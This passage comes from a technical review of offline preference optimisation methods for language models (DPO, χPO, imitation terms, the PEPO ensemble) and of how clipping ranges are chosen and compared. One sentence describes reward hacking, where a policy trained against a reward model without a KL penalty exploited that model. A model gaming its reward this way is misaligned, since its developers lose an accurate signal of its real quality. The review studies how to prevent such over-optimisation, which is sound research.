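This guarantee carries over to the loss that developers can train only if the maximum and minimum can be swapped. Liu and colleagues assume a condition close to convexity. For any two reward functions in the learner's class, the class must contain another that does at least as well as a weighted average of the two, whatever the policy. A class that contains all weighted averages of its members satisfies this condition. Huang and colleagues show that without a condition of this kind, DPO with an imitation term can lose its single-policy guarantee.

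In the four-response example, when the data contain neither the good nor the bad response, the objective has the same value for the right and wrong policies at every η. The two candidate reward functions fit the data equally well, and the resulting policies differ only in swapping the probabilities of the good and bad responses. The reference gives those two responses equal probability, so the imitation term is the same for both policies. Imitating the responses in the data would not help, because both policies give those responses the same probabilities.

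The next table adds the average of the two functions, with n = 10 and β = 0.1 as before.

| Reward function | Reward of good response | Reward of bad response | Promised value | True loss against always answering safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0.707 | −0.468 |
| Swapped | 0 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.468 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.002 |

If the learner may choose the average, it will, because that function fits the data as well as the others and predicts the lowest value. The resulting policy gives the safe response a probability of 0.83 and loses almost nothing. If the average is not available, the learner must pick one of the extremes, and the wrong one leads to a policy that gives the bad response a probability of 0.937. This failure comes entirely from the swap. When the policy can take any form, the worst-case objective itself leads to the policy in the last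 row, which hedges against both functions, even if the adversary can use only the two extremes.

It is hard to say whether this matters for language models. Averaging two implicit rewards means taking the geometric mean of two policies and rescaling it over all possible responses, and a network of the same design is not guaranteed to be able to represent the result. A network with billions of parameters may come close, but neither the theorem nor the counterexample shows how close it needs to be.

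Cen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which makes the class convex. Their loss also shrinks as 1/√N, but the bound includes a term for how well the data cover the difference between the trained policy and the calibration policy. This is weaker than a single-policy guarantee, because the bound is small only if the data cover whatever policy training produces.

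### Tests of the imitation term

Liu and colleagues compared DPO with and without imitation on two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other on Gemma. They kept β, the batch size and the learning rate the same for both losses and used GPT-4 as the judge.

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, with imitation | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons between the two (% won) | 44.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
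| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | 21.15 | 23.28 | 15.36 | 15.51 |

The imitation term does better on every measure, but the margins are small. Each direct comparison used 150 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so the leads of 6 and 4 points over an even split are each weak evidence.

The test also provides little evidence about over-optimisation. Liu and colleagues treat the falling probability of preferred responses under DPO as the sign of this, and report that the probability stayed notably higher with the imitation term. That result was almost inevitable, because the term directly rewards that probability. Shi and colleagues also found that a higher probability does not reliably mean better answers.

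Cen and colleagues come closer to a direct test because they tracked accuracy during training. In the training split of ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they paired each correct answer with each of the question's incorrect ones. They trained Flan-T5-XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, tuning every method on validation data. DPO's accuracy fell markedly after 1,000 iterations and kept falling, while the version with the extra term held steady.

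This is good evidence that the term stabilises long training. It is less informative about unfamiliar responses, because the data include every answer option for each training question. In open-ended writing, the danger comes from the many answers that nobody has compared.

### Distance from the reference and uncertainty about the reward

A policy's distance from the reference is only a proxy for uncertainty about its reward, and there are two opposite objections to using it. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) argues that staying close to the reference gives too little protection. It proves that a single sample of a low-reward response can lead many preference-optimisation methods, including DPO, IPO and χPO, to a very poor policy, even when the data cover the good responses well.

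How serious this is for χPO depends on β. Suppose a bad response makes up one in 1,000 samples from the reference and wins its only comparison by luck. χPO's clip removes that pair's gradient once the reward difference reaches 2R. If the other response stays near its reference probability, the bad response's density ratio can then reach about 1 + 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is 21, which gives the bad response a probability of about 2%. With β = 0.005, the limit is 401 and the probability could reach 40%. DPO's logarithm would allow a ratio in the hundreds of millions even at β = 0.1. So χPO protects against a bad response that wins by luck, but only if β suits the amount of data.

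*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the opposite criticism, that a KL penalty is too pessimistic. Its method, PET, fine-tunes the reward model to give low estimates, and PPO then optimises the policy against that model without a KL penalty. This avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the policy was optimised against an ordinary reward model without the penalty. It also found good policies with a large KL divergence from the reference, which a KL penalty strong enough to prevent hacking would have excluded.

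This agrees with the theory of explicit pessimism, in which the margin provides the protection and the KL term only adds a bias. However, training again takes two stages, and PPO has to generate responses throughout the second, although these need no new labels.

A third approach keeps a separate reward model but trains the policy without reinforcement learning. Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train the policy so that its implicit reward differences match those of an explicit reward model. For a pair a and b, the loss is

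(β log z(a) − β log z(b) − [r(a) − r(b)])².

If the reward model's estimate of the gap is 0.11 and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the quotient of the two ratios is about 3. Increasing the quotient further raises this loss, whereas it always lowers the DPO loss. A single reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues use a set of plausible ones.

### Agreement between separately trained models

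PEPO applies the ensemble idea directly to DPO, with no reward model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the comparisons into L separate parts and train one policy on each. To answer a prompt, they combine the policies by taking, for each response, the lowest probability any of them gives it.

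Suppose there are two policies and three possible responses. (The example leaves out a correction that puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale.)

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lower of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Besides A, each policy gives high probability to a different response, perhaps because of a few lucky comparisons in its share of the data. Combining the policies keeps the probability of A high, because it is high under each of them, and reduces the probabilities of B and C.

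The rescaling, like DPO's Z, is impossible to compute for a language model, but rejection sampling avoids it. One policy proposes a response, and the procedure accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives it divided by the proposer's own. In the example, the procedure accepts three proposals in four, but it accepts long answers much less often. If another policy gives each token of a 200-token answer 2% less probability than the proposer does, the chance of acceptance is 0.98^200, or 1.8%. Barla and colleagues therefore combine the policies token by token in their main experiments, which is faster but only approximates the rule in the proof.

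The proof has to show that the combined estimate is pessimistic, meaning that it rarely overstates a response's advantage over a typical response in the data. The split is one of two features that make it pessimistic. If each policy is as likely to underestimate a response as to overestimate it, the chance that all L overestimate it is 1 in 2^L.

The other is a shift inside DPO's sigmoid, which has the same effect as adding two imaginary losses to a response's record in each comparison. A response that won 3 of 4 meetings with another has an estimated lead of log 3, or 1.10. With two extra losses it has won 3 of 6, and its estimated lead falls to 0. If it had won 300 of 400, two extra losses would only lower the lead from 1.10 to 1.08. Unlike a fixed penalty on distance, this adjustment shrinks as evidence accumulates.

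Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for reward minus the KL penalty. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. For χPO and for DPO with imitation, it grows with the square of that coefficient if the developer does not know it in advance. (Barla and colleagues' detailed comparison gives a fourth power for the imitation method, but the square follows from Liu and colleagues' bound, since c² is at most the coverage coefficient.)

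Their proof treats every response as a separate case, and the number of comparisons it requires also grows with the square of the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the bound is not useful for a real language model. The guarantees for χPO and for the worst-case objective depend instead on the size of the class of policies or rewards, which can be far smaller than the number of responses.

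The formula for L is also conservative. It gives 32 policies for one prompt, 20 responses and a 5% chance of failure, but three worked best in Barla and colleagues' test with 20 responses.

### When another model wrote the responses

PEPO's main attraction is that it does not require the reference policy to have generated the data. Preference datasets often contain answers from other models, including proprietary ones whose probabilities nobody outside the company can compute. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4.

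Barla and colleagues show how χPO can fail in a test with three responses, whose average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1. The best response makes up 93% of the data, but the reference gives it a probability of only 0.00025 and gives one of the others 0.9995. χPO keeps the best response's probability low because the reference rarely produces it, even though the data contain ample evidence that it is good. At the test's β of 0.001, χPO could raise that probability only to about 12% even if it were given the exact rewards. DPO also fails, because it can overestimate one of the two responses that are rare in the data. PEPO finds the best response once there are enough comparisons.

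The mismatch is extreme, and in real training the reference usually gives good answers a higher probability than this. It still shows that the density ratio reflects how probable a response is under the reference, which matches how well the data cover that response only when the reference generated the data.

Barla and colleagues make the same objection to DPO with imitation, but it is weaker there. Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires a baseline that the data cover, and the preferred responses automatically provide one. Each is chosen from two sampled responses, so a response can be at most twice as common among the preferred responses as in the data as a whole. The theorem assumes the exact average over the baseline, which a developer can estimate from the preferred responses without knowing the underlying probabilities, but it also requires convexity, which is harder to satisfy.

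### PEPO's results with language models

Barla and colleagues trained several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured how often the trained models beat the initial model on AlpacaEval 2.0. With DPO, the win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. With PEPO, it rose and levelled off, provided L was large enough (three policies for the Llama model and two for the others). For the Mistral-based models, a larger L lowered the win rate because each policy had less data. The next table compares each method at its own best epoch.

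| Initial model | PEPO (%) | χPO (%) | DPO with imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

PEPO leads χPO by about 5 points on both, roughly 2.5 standard errors each time if the errors are independent. The standard errors account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. Choosing the best epoch removes most of the harm from over-optimisation, so the table measures peak quality. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that most well-tuned losses reach similar peaks on an easy task, so a 5-point gap is notable.

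Pessimism may not explain all of the improvement, because combining several models often improves predictions even without it. Barla and colleagues also tried a softer rule, which takes the average probability across policies and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. Their proof still works if that multiple is √(L − 1), where L is the number of policies (about 1.4 for three). In practice, a multiple of 0.1, which is close to plain averaging, worked better.

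A more fundamental limit is that the policies can share errors. Splitting the data protects against chance errors in the comparisons, which differ from one part to the next. But if annotators prefer long answers throughout the dataset, every policy will learn to write long answers, and taking the lowest probability will not correct this. The policies also share one frozen base model and differ only in their adapters, which are small trained add-ons, so they may extrapolate to unfamiliar responses in similar ways. Gao and colleagues inferred that reward errors have more structure than independent noise, and an ensemble offers little defence against such structured errors.

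Because the policies share a base model, each adapter adds only 0.5% to 1.5% to the number of parameters. The policies can train in parallel on their smaller datasets. Generation is slower than with DPO because every policy must score the output. PEPO also produces a procedure for combining models rather than a single set of weights, so it suits the last stage of training and is difficult to use as the starting point for further training.

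### Does caution offline cause trouble online?

Developers often follow offline training with an online stage. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious starting point makes that stage less safe, contrary to what one might expect. They trained the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 by DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, then trained each resulting model further by reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and the true measure of quality was the share of exactly correct answers.

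To measure damage, they divide the reward-model score by its starting size, do the same for accuracy, and subtract the second ratio from the first. A positive gap means the score has grown faster than accuracy. The total damage is the sum of the positive gaps over the run.

| β in offline training | Total damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
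| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage rises nearly fivefold from the lowest β to the highest. Sahoo and colleagues describe the relationship as statistically significant, but chance alone would put three results in this order one time in six. They report one result for each β, with no margin of error.

A more serious flaw is that the measure depends heavily on the starting values. If the reward-model score starts at 0.1, a rise of 1 counts as a gap of 10, while the same rise from a start of 1 counts as a gap of 1. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell as low as minus 3 million, which an accuracy of zero at the first measurement would explain. The formula adds about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to the starting value to avoid dividing by zero, and a later accuracy of 36% divided by that is 3 million. If accuracy started at zero, a single correct answer would make the gap hugely negative, and the total ignores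 negative gaps. The low damage at β = 0.310 may therefore be an accident of the first measurement.

The proposed mechanism has little support either. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the policy less varied, which leaves it more exposed to flaws in the reward models. But all three policies had almost the same entropy after offline training (0.81 to 0.82), and the most cautious one gained entropy online. The main text claims that entropy falls as β rises, but the appendix contains a proof of the opposite. The most cautious policy's answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the other policies' answers. The only measurement that fits the proposed mechanism is the greater disagreement between reward models at high β.

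The experiment does not isolate the offline stage, because the strength of the online penalty also increased with β. Even the lowest β was three times the largest value that Gorbatovski and colleagues found best for DPO on any of their tasks, and about a hundred times the smallest such value. The results therefore do not bear directly on the settings that developers normally use, or on over-optimisation during offline training. It remains unclear whether a model that stays very close to its reference is a good starting point for learning from new rewards. Finding out would take repeated runs and a measure that does not depend on the first few answers.

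### How the methods compare

The methods for offline training differ most in what they assume about the data.

| Method | What it treats with suspicion | What it must know | Extra cost compared with DPO | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Responses with a large density ratio | A reference that generated the data, or nearly so | Almost none | 1 billion parameters |
| DPO with imitation (Liu and colleagues) | Rewards that raise the policy above a baseline without support from the data | Samples from a baseline the data cover, such as the preferred responses | One more term in the loss | About 7 billion |
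| DPO with a penalty on promised value (Cen and colleagues) | Reward functions that promise a high value | A calibration policy | One more term in the loss | 13 billion |
| PEPO (Barla and colleagues) | Responses on which separately trained policies disagree | Nothing about who wrote the responses | Several adapters and slower generation | 34 billion |

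## How clipping ranges are chosen and compared

The guarantee for χPO requires clipping the difference between two implicit rewards to the interval ±2R, where R is the largest possible reward. Nobody knows R in practice, and Huang and colleagues used a quite different range in their experiments. Other ranges come from statistical rules, conventions from online training, or trying several values. The same number can mean very different things in different methods.

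### What the theoretical range allows

True rewards between 0 and R differ by at most R, so a limit of 2R never cuts off a difference that the correct policy needs. The density ratio at which the limit takes effect depends on β and on the link function. Suppose R = 1, β = 0.05 and the rejected response keeps its reference probability. The χPO difference reaches 2 when

0.05 · (z + log z − 1) = 2,

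so z + log z = 41, and the preferred response has a ratio of about 37. With DPO's link, the same limit takes effect only when log z = 40, at a ratio of e⁴⁰. The next table gives the ratio for other values of β.

| β | Ratio at which a limit of 2 takes effect, χPO | Same limit, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 0.05 | 37 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.005 | 395 | 5 × 10¹⁷³ |

The χPO limit is this tight only when the preferred response becomes more probable. If the preferred response stays at its reference probability and the rejected one becomes less probable, the difference at β = 0.05 reaches 2 only when the rejected response's ratio falls to about e⁻³⁹. The ratio for DPO is similar, at e⁻⁴⁰, because the chi-squared part of the χPO link is close to zero at small ratios.

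A developer who wants to use ±2R has to guess R. Under the Bradley–Terry model, R = 1 implies that annotators never prefer one response to another more than 73% of the time, while R = 3 allows up to 95%. If the developer assumes R = 1 and some true differences are 3, the clip stops the gradient on those pairs once the model predicts an 88% preference, although annotators agree 95% of the time. Assuming R = 3 avoids this but raises the ratio in the example from 37 to 116. It also loosens Huang and colleagues' error bound for χPO, which contains a factor of exp(2R), because that factor rises from 7 to 403. Estimating R from data would take many labels for the same pair, because one label is not enough to tell a 73% preference from a 95% one.

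Huang and colleagues also analyse a two-stage method that first fits a reward model and then optimises the policy with a chi-squared penalty. There the developer can clip the rewards themselves to the interval from 0 to R, but very large density ratios can still make the penalty hard to estimate from a sample of prompts. Their solution is to replace z in the penalty with

z / (1 + ηz),

which can never exceed 1/η. The guarantee allows η up to β/(8R). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, this gives η = 0.00625 and a ceiling of 160. A ratio of 37 then counts as 30, and a ratio of 1,000 as 138. The most that the penalty can charge for a response is β/η, or 8R, which is eight times the whole range of rewards. The cap therefore makes the penalty easier to estimate without making a large ratio worthwhile.

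### The range used in the χPO experiments

Huang and colleagues placed a clip inside the modified link function from their experiments:

exp(clip(α · log z, −88, 20)) + γ · log z.

Without the clip, the first term is z^α, so the clip applies to the logarithm of each response's ratio, not to the difference between two rewards. The clip was introduced because the exponential tended to underflow when log z was very negative, and because capping the upper end reduced numerical instability.

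The lower limit fits single-precision arithmetic, in which the smallest number stored at full precision is about e⁻⁸⁷. The upper limit is lower than it needs to be to prevent overflow, which begins at about e⁸⁹. Huang and colleagues support an upper limit with their result that the optimal policy's ratio is at most 1 + R/β, though they note that they do not know R. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, this bound is 21, far below the maximum ratios the clip allows, which are 485 million at α = 1 and about 5 × 10³⁴ at α = ¼.

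At those ratios the clip also weakens the penalty, because the first term of the link becomes constant and only γ · log z, a scaled version of DPO's link, still varies. This probably matters little, because a pair's own gradient almost vanishes at much smaller ratios. At α = 1 and β = 0.05, a preferred response with a ratio of 1,000 already has an implicit reward of about 50, and raising it further would barely reduce the loss.

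All the χPO runs used the range from −88 to 20. Huang and colleagues searched over α and γ but report no test of another range, and they list no value for R among their settings. χPO's robustness in those runs is therefore not evidence for any particular width of the clip on reward differences.

### Caps that grow with the amount of data

Statisticians face a similar choice when they cap importance weights, and the best cap rises with the number of samples. In the earlier example of a response with a weight of 50, the cap that minimises the root-mean-square error for n samples is 50/(1 + 99/n). This gives a cap of 4.6 for 10 samples, 25 for 100 and 45 for 1,000.

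That formula requires the true probabilities, which a developer would not have, whereas a cap of √n requires only the number of samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average weight is 1 and no capped weight exceeds √n, so the variance of the estimate is at most √n/n, or 1/√n. The bias also shrinks as n grows, because a higher cap clips fewer of the weights. In the example, the rule gives a cap of 10 for 100 samples and an error of 0.41, compared with 0.50 without a cap. From 2,500 samples onwards, the cap is at least 50 and has no effect.

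χPO's range looks fixed by comparison, but it behaves in much the same way if β is well chosen. The limit on reward differences takes effect at a ratio of roughly 2R/β. The theory calls for a β that shrinks as 1/√n, so this ratio grows as √n. With a hundred times as much data, β might fall from 0.05 to 0.005, and the ratio in the example would rise from 37 to 395. A fixed interval on the ratio itself, such as the 0.1 to 1.9 that Baheti and colleagues used for A-LoL, does not widen in this way, so its bias remains however large the dataset becomes.

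### A sweep on image models

The most direct way to choose a range is to try several. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, did this for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. Their method applies a DPO loss to individual steps and multiplies the difference between the two log ratios by a weight. The weight is the inverse of an importance ratio between the trained model and the process that produced the data, clipped to 1 ± ε. (The derivation in their appendix divides by the clipped weight instead, which would reverse the direction of the correction.)

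Six values of ε from 0.05 to 0.5 were tested on two models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. Quality was measured with HPSv2, a reward model trained on human judgements of images. On both models, 0.10 scored best, 0.20 was very close, and wider ranges did gradually worse. The narrowest range, 0.05, did worse than 0.10 but still improved on the untrained models, scoring 0.2853 against 0.2812 for SDXL and 0.2720 against 0.2699 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

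Yang and colleagues attribute the decline at wide ranges to noisier gradients, which is plausible. They attribute the decline at 0.05 to under-training, arguing that the clip affects too many steps. This is less convincing because, as in A-LoL, a clipped weight still multiplies the gradient rather than removing it. Unless the narrower range also discards steps, it mainly keeps the weights near 1, so the loss approaches ordinary DPO.

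They also argue that the weight discourages over-optimisation. If the data come from the reference, the weight is 1/z, and the weighted log ratio, (log z)/z, peaks at z = e and then falls. But the clip removes this peak at every setting in the sweep. Even at ε = 0.5, the weight stops falling when z reaches 2, and the weighted log ratio then grows without limit. This upper bound is therefore unlikely to explain why SIPO is more stable than DPO.

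The sweep cannot separate the effect of ε from that of β. Because the weight multiplies the whole difference, it acts like a separate β for each pair. This effective β lies between 0.9 and 1.1 times the chosen value at ε = 0.10, and between 0.5 and 1.5 times at ε = 0.5. Yang and colleagues do not report tuning β separately for each range or repeating any runs. They note that 0.1 and 0.2 are common defaults in online reinforcement learning. The agreement between the two models may partly explain why those defaults work, or it may be a coincidence.

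Sweeps of this kind are rare for offline language-model objectives. SIPO predicts that its method will carry over to language models but tests it only on images and video. The best-documented clipping ranges for language models therefore come from online training.

### Why online ranges differ a thousandfold

Online methods compare the current policy with the recent policy that generated the batch, not with a fixed reference. For example, in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split each batch into four parts and took a gradient step on each. The ratios returned to 1 with the next batch, so the clipping range limited the policy's movement over those four steps rather than over all of training.

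Zheng and colleagues compare two methods with very different clipping ranges. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a version of PPO that scores each response against the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. It clips the probability ratio of each token, and they used limits of 0.8 and 1.27, which they describe as carefully tuned. Their own method, GSPO, clips one ratio for the whole response, with limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004.

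The limits differ so much because GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = (probability of the response now / probability under the recent policy)^(1/L),

where L is the number of tokens. Some tokens become more likely and others less, so the mean stays much closer to 1 than most of the individual ratios do. If a single token in a 1,000-token response doubles in probability and the others stay the same, s is 1.0007, which is already above GSPO's upper limit. GRPO would clip only that one token.

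χPO uses the ratio of the whole response without taking the root, so its limits follow yet another scale. The table converts between them, using GSPO's upper limit and the χPO ratio of 37 from the example with β = 0.05.

| Response length in tokens | Whole-response ratio at GSPO's upper limit | Geometric mean token ratio at χPO's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.037 |
| 1,000 | 1.49 | 1.0036 |
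| 10,000 | 55 | 1.00036 |

GSPO's limit is much stricter than χPO's for short responses. The two limits are equal at about 9,000 tokens, and χPO's is stricter for longer responses. The difference in what the ratios are measured against matters even more. If a 1,000-token response reached GSPO's upper limit in each of 100 successive batches, its probability would grow by a factor of about e⁴⁰, which is the ratio at which a limit of ±2 first takes effect in DPO.

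Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models*, describe an earlier method whose limit on the log ratio of a whole response grows with the square root of the response's length. This scale would be natural if the changes in different tokens were independent, because the standard deviation of a sum of independent terms grows with the square root of their number. It falls between χPO's limit, which does not grow with length, and GSPO's, which grows in proportion to it. Which of the three suits offline preference data is an open question, and it matters for datasets that mix short and long responses.

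### Ranges that adapt during training

Several recent online methods replace fixed limits with rules. Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, widen the range for tokens that the recent policy considered unlikely. If q is a token's probability under that policy, the upper limit on its ratio is

½ + ½ · √(1 + 4ε/q),

up to a maximum of 10. With ε = 0.2, the limit is 2 for a token with a probability of 0.1, 5 for one with a probability of 0.01, and 10 for one with a probability of 0.001. Under a fixed limit of 1.2, the token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanished, whereas this rule lets it rise to 0.05.

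Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, instead widen the upper limit for correct answers to hard problems. For a group of k answers, of which c are correct, the width above 1 is

ε_low + (ε_max − ε_low) · (k − c)/(k − 1).

With eight answers in a group and widths of 0.003 and 0.005, the upper limit for a correct answer is 1.005 if it is the only correct one, 1.0041 if four are correct, and 1.003 if all eight are. The argument behind the rule starts from the same KL-optimal policy as DPO, under which answers with larger advantages should move further.

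Both rules are designed to encourage exploration. Copying them into offline training could do harm, because if a rare response had won its comparison by luck, no later batch would correct the mistake. Offline, there is a case for narrowing the range for responses to which the reference policy gives little probability. χPO's steeper link function has a related effect.

CSPO, a method from Yang, Tian and colleagues, sets the clipping limits at chosen quantiles of recent response ratios, for instance the 1st and 99th percentiles, and widens the interval if necessary to include 1. The limits stay fixed while the policy trains on one batch. Yang and colleagues prove that the share of new ratios outside the interval is at most the target share set by the quantiles, plus terms for sampling error and for changes in the policy. They warn that the target share does not limit the KL divergence or guarantee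 a higher reward.

This warning is more serious for offline training, because ratios to a fixed reference never reset to 1 as CSPO's do with every batch. Suppose the middle 98% of these ratios lie between 0.9 and 1.1 early in training and between 0.01 and 100 later on. Limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles would widen from the first range to the second, along with the drift they are meant to control. A developer could still use quantiles to choose an initial range that affects a known share of pairs, provided the range then stays fixed.

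### What online comparisons reveal about width

Online results do not support judging a clipping range by how much it clips. Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet learned faster from the same computation. Changing the ranges did not alter the size of the difference in clipping. They conclude that GRPO's gradients on individual tokens are noisy.

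In the DCPO experiments, by contrast, the method that clipped the smallest share of tokens was the most accurate. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, GSPO clipped more than 11% of tokens, while DCPO clipped about a tenth of GRPO's share. DCPO averaged 45.2% accuracy over three benchmarks with 32 sampled answers per problem, against 43.3% for GSPO and 41.6% for GRPO. Yang and colleagues also changed how advantages are calculated and how the loss is averaged, but the new clipping range beat both alternatives when tested by itself.

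So one method improved on GRPO while clipping far more tokens, and another while clipping far fewer. The share of clipped tokens also depends on how confident the model is. After about 60 training steps in the DCPO experiments, roughly 95% of tokens had a probability above 0.9. Such a token cannot reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability cannot exceed 1. A low share of clipped tokens may therefore mean only that most tokens are already too probable to reach that ratio.

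A good clipping range for one model can also be far too wide or too narrow for another. Jia and colleagues used a lower width of 0.003 and an upper width of up to 0.005 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger one, they used 0.00007 and up to 0.0003, because its ratios drifted much less. The two models are about the same size, but their lower widths differ by a factor of 43, so copying a range from a published paper is risky even when the method is the same.

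Their study provides some of the best evidence that the shape of a range matters. They compared a symmetric range, a range with a wider upper limit and the adaptive rule on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using several random seeds. Late in training, models trained with the adaptive rule solved more problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, both with one attempt and with 256. They also switched a model to the adaptive rule after 600 steps with the wider upper limit, which improved its later results. This makes it less likely that the difference arose earlier in training for some other reason. However, the test has only 30 problems. The rewards also came from a program that checks answers, and the result might differ with learned rewards that have errors of their own.

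### How to compare ranges fairly

The hardest part of comparing clipping ranges fairly is separating the effect of the range from that of β. In χPO, a limit of ±1 at β = 0.05 and a limit of ±2 at β = 0.1 both take effect at a ratio of 18. The settings still differ in the model's predicted preference at the limit, which is 73% for the first and 88% for the second. But testing both limits at a single β would mostly compare how far each lets the policy move. Each range should therefore have its own search over β, with the same number of trials.

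Before running such a search, a developer can record how many pairs reach the limit. If none do under either of two ranges, training is identical and any difference in results is noise. Counting pairs at the upper and lower limits separately helps, because in χPO the lower limit removes much larger gradients, and an average over the two could hide this.

Comparing clipping ranges requires repeated runs because the effects are likely to be small. χPO's best win rate had a standard error of 1.3 points with three seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 points between runs if the error reflects the seeds alone. If two ranges were compared with three seeds each, a difference of less than about 3.7 points would be within two standard errors of zero. A 2-point difference would need about ten seeds per range to reach two standard errors.

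Training length can decide the result of a comparison. In the SIPO paper's video experiments, DPO raised the score of a 2-billion-parameter model from 80.9 to 81.2 after 500 steps, close to SIPO's 81.5. After 1,000 steps, DPO had fallen to 67.3, while SIPO was at 81.7. A comparison at 500 steps would have missed nearly all of SIPO's benefit. A developer comparing clipping ranges should train with each one for the same number of steps and measure quality at several points, including some well past the usual stopping point.

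Plotting quality against KL divergence from the reference policy shows whether a clipping range achieves anything that changing β or stopping earlier could not. If the results for two ranges fall on the same curve, the narrower range only stops the policy sooner. A better range would give higher quality at the same KL, or let the policy move further from the reference before quality falls.

The final judge should not have been used in training or in choosing the settings. If six clipping ranges are equally good, picking the one with the highest noisy score overstates its performance by about 1.3 standard errors on average, so its final score should come from new runs and new prompts.

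No published comparison of offline clipping ranges discussed here meets all these conditions. The SIPO sweep comes closest in the number of ranges tested, and its judge was separate from the training labels, but it lacks repeated runs and a search over β for each range. Huang and colleagues used three seeds, several training lengths and a separate judge, and they recorded KL divergence, but they tested only one clipping range. Among the online studies, Jia and colleagues compared different ranges over several seeds and recorded how often each clipped. They matched the widths of the fixed and adaptive ranges instead of tuning each separately, which isolates the effect of the adaptive rule but does not show how well the best fixed range would have done.
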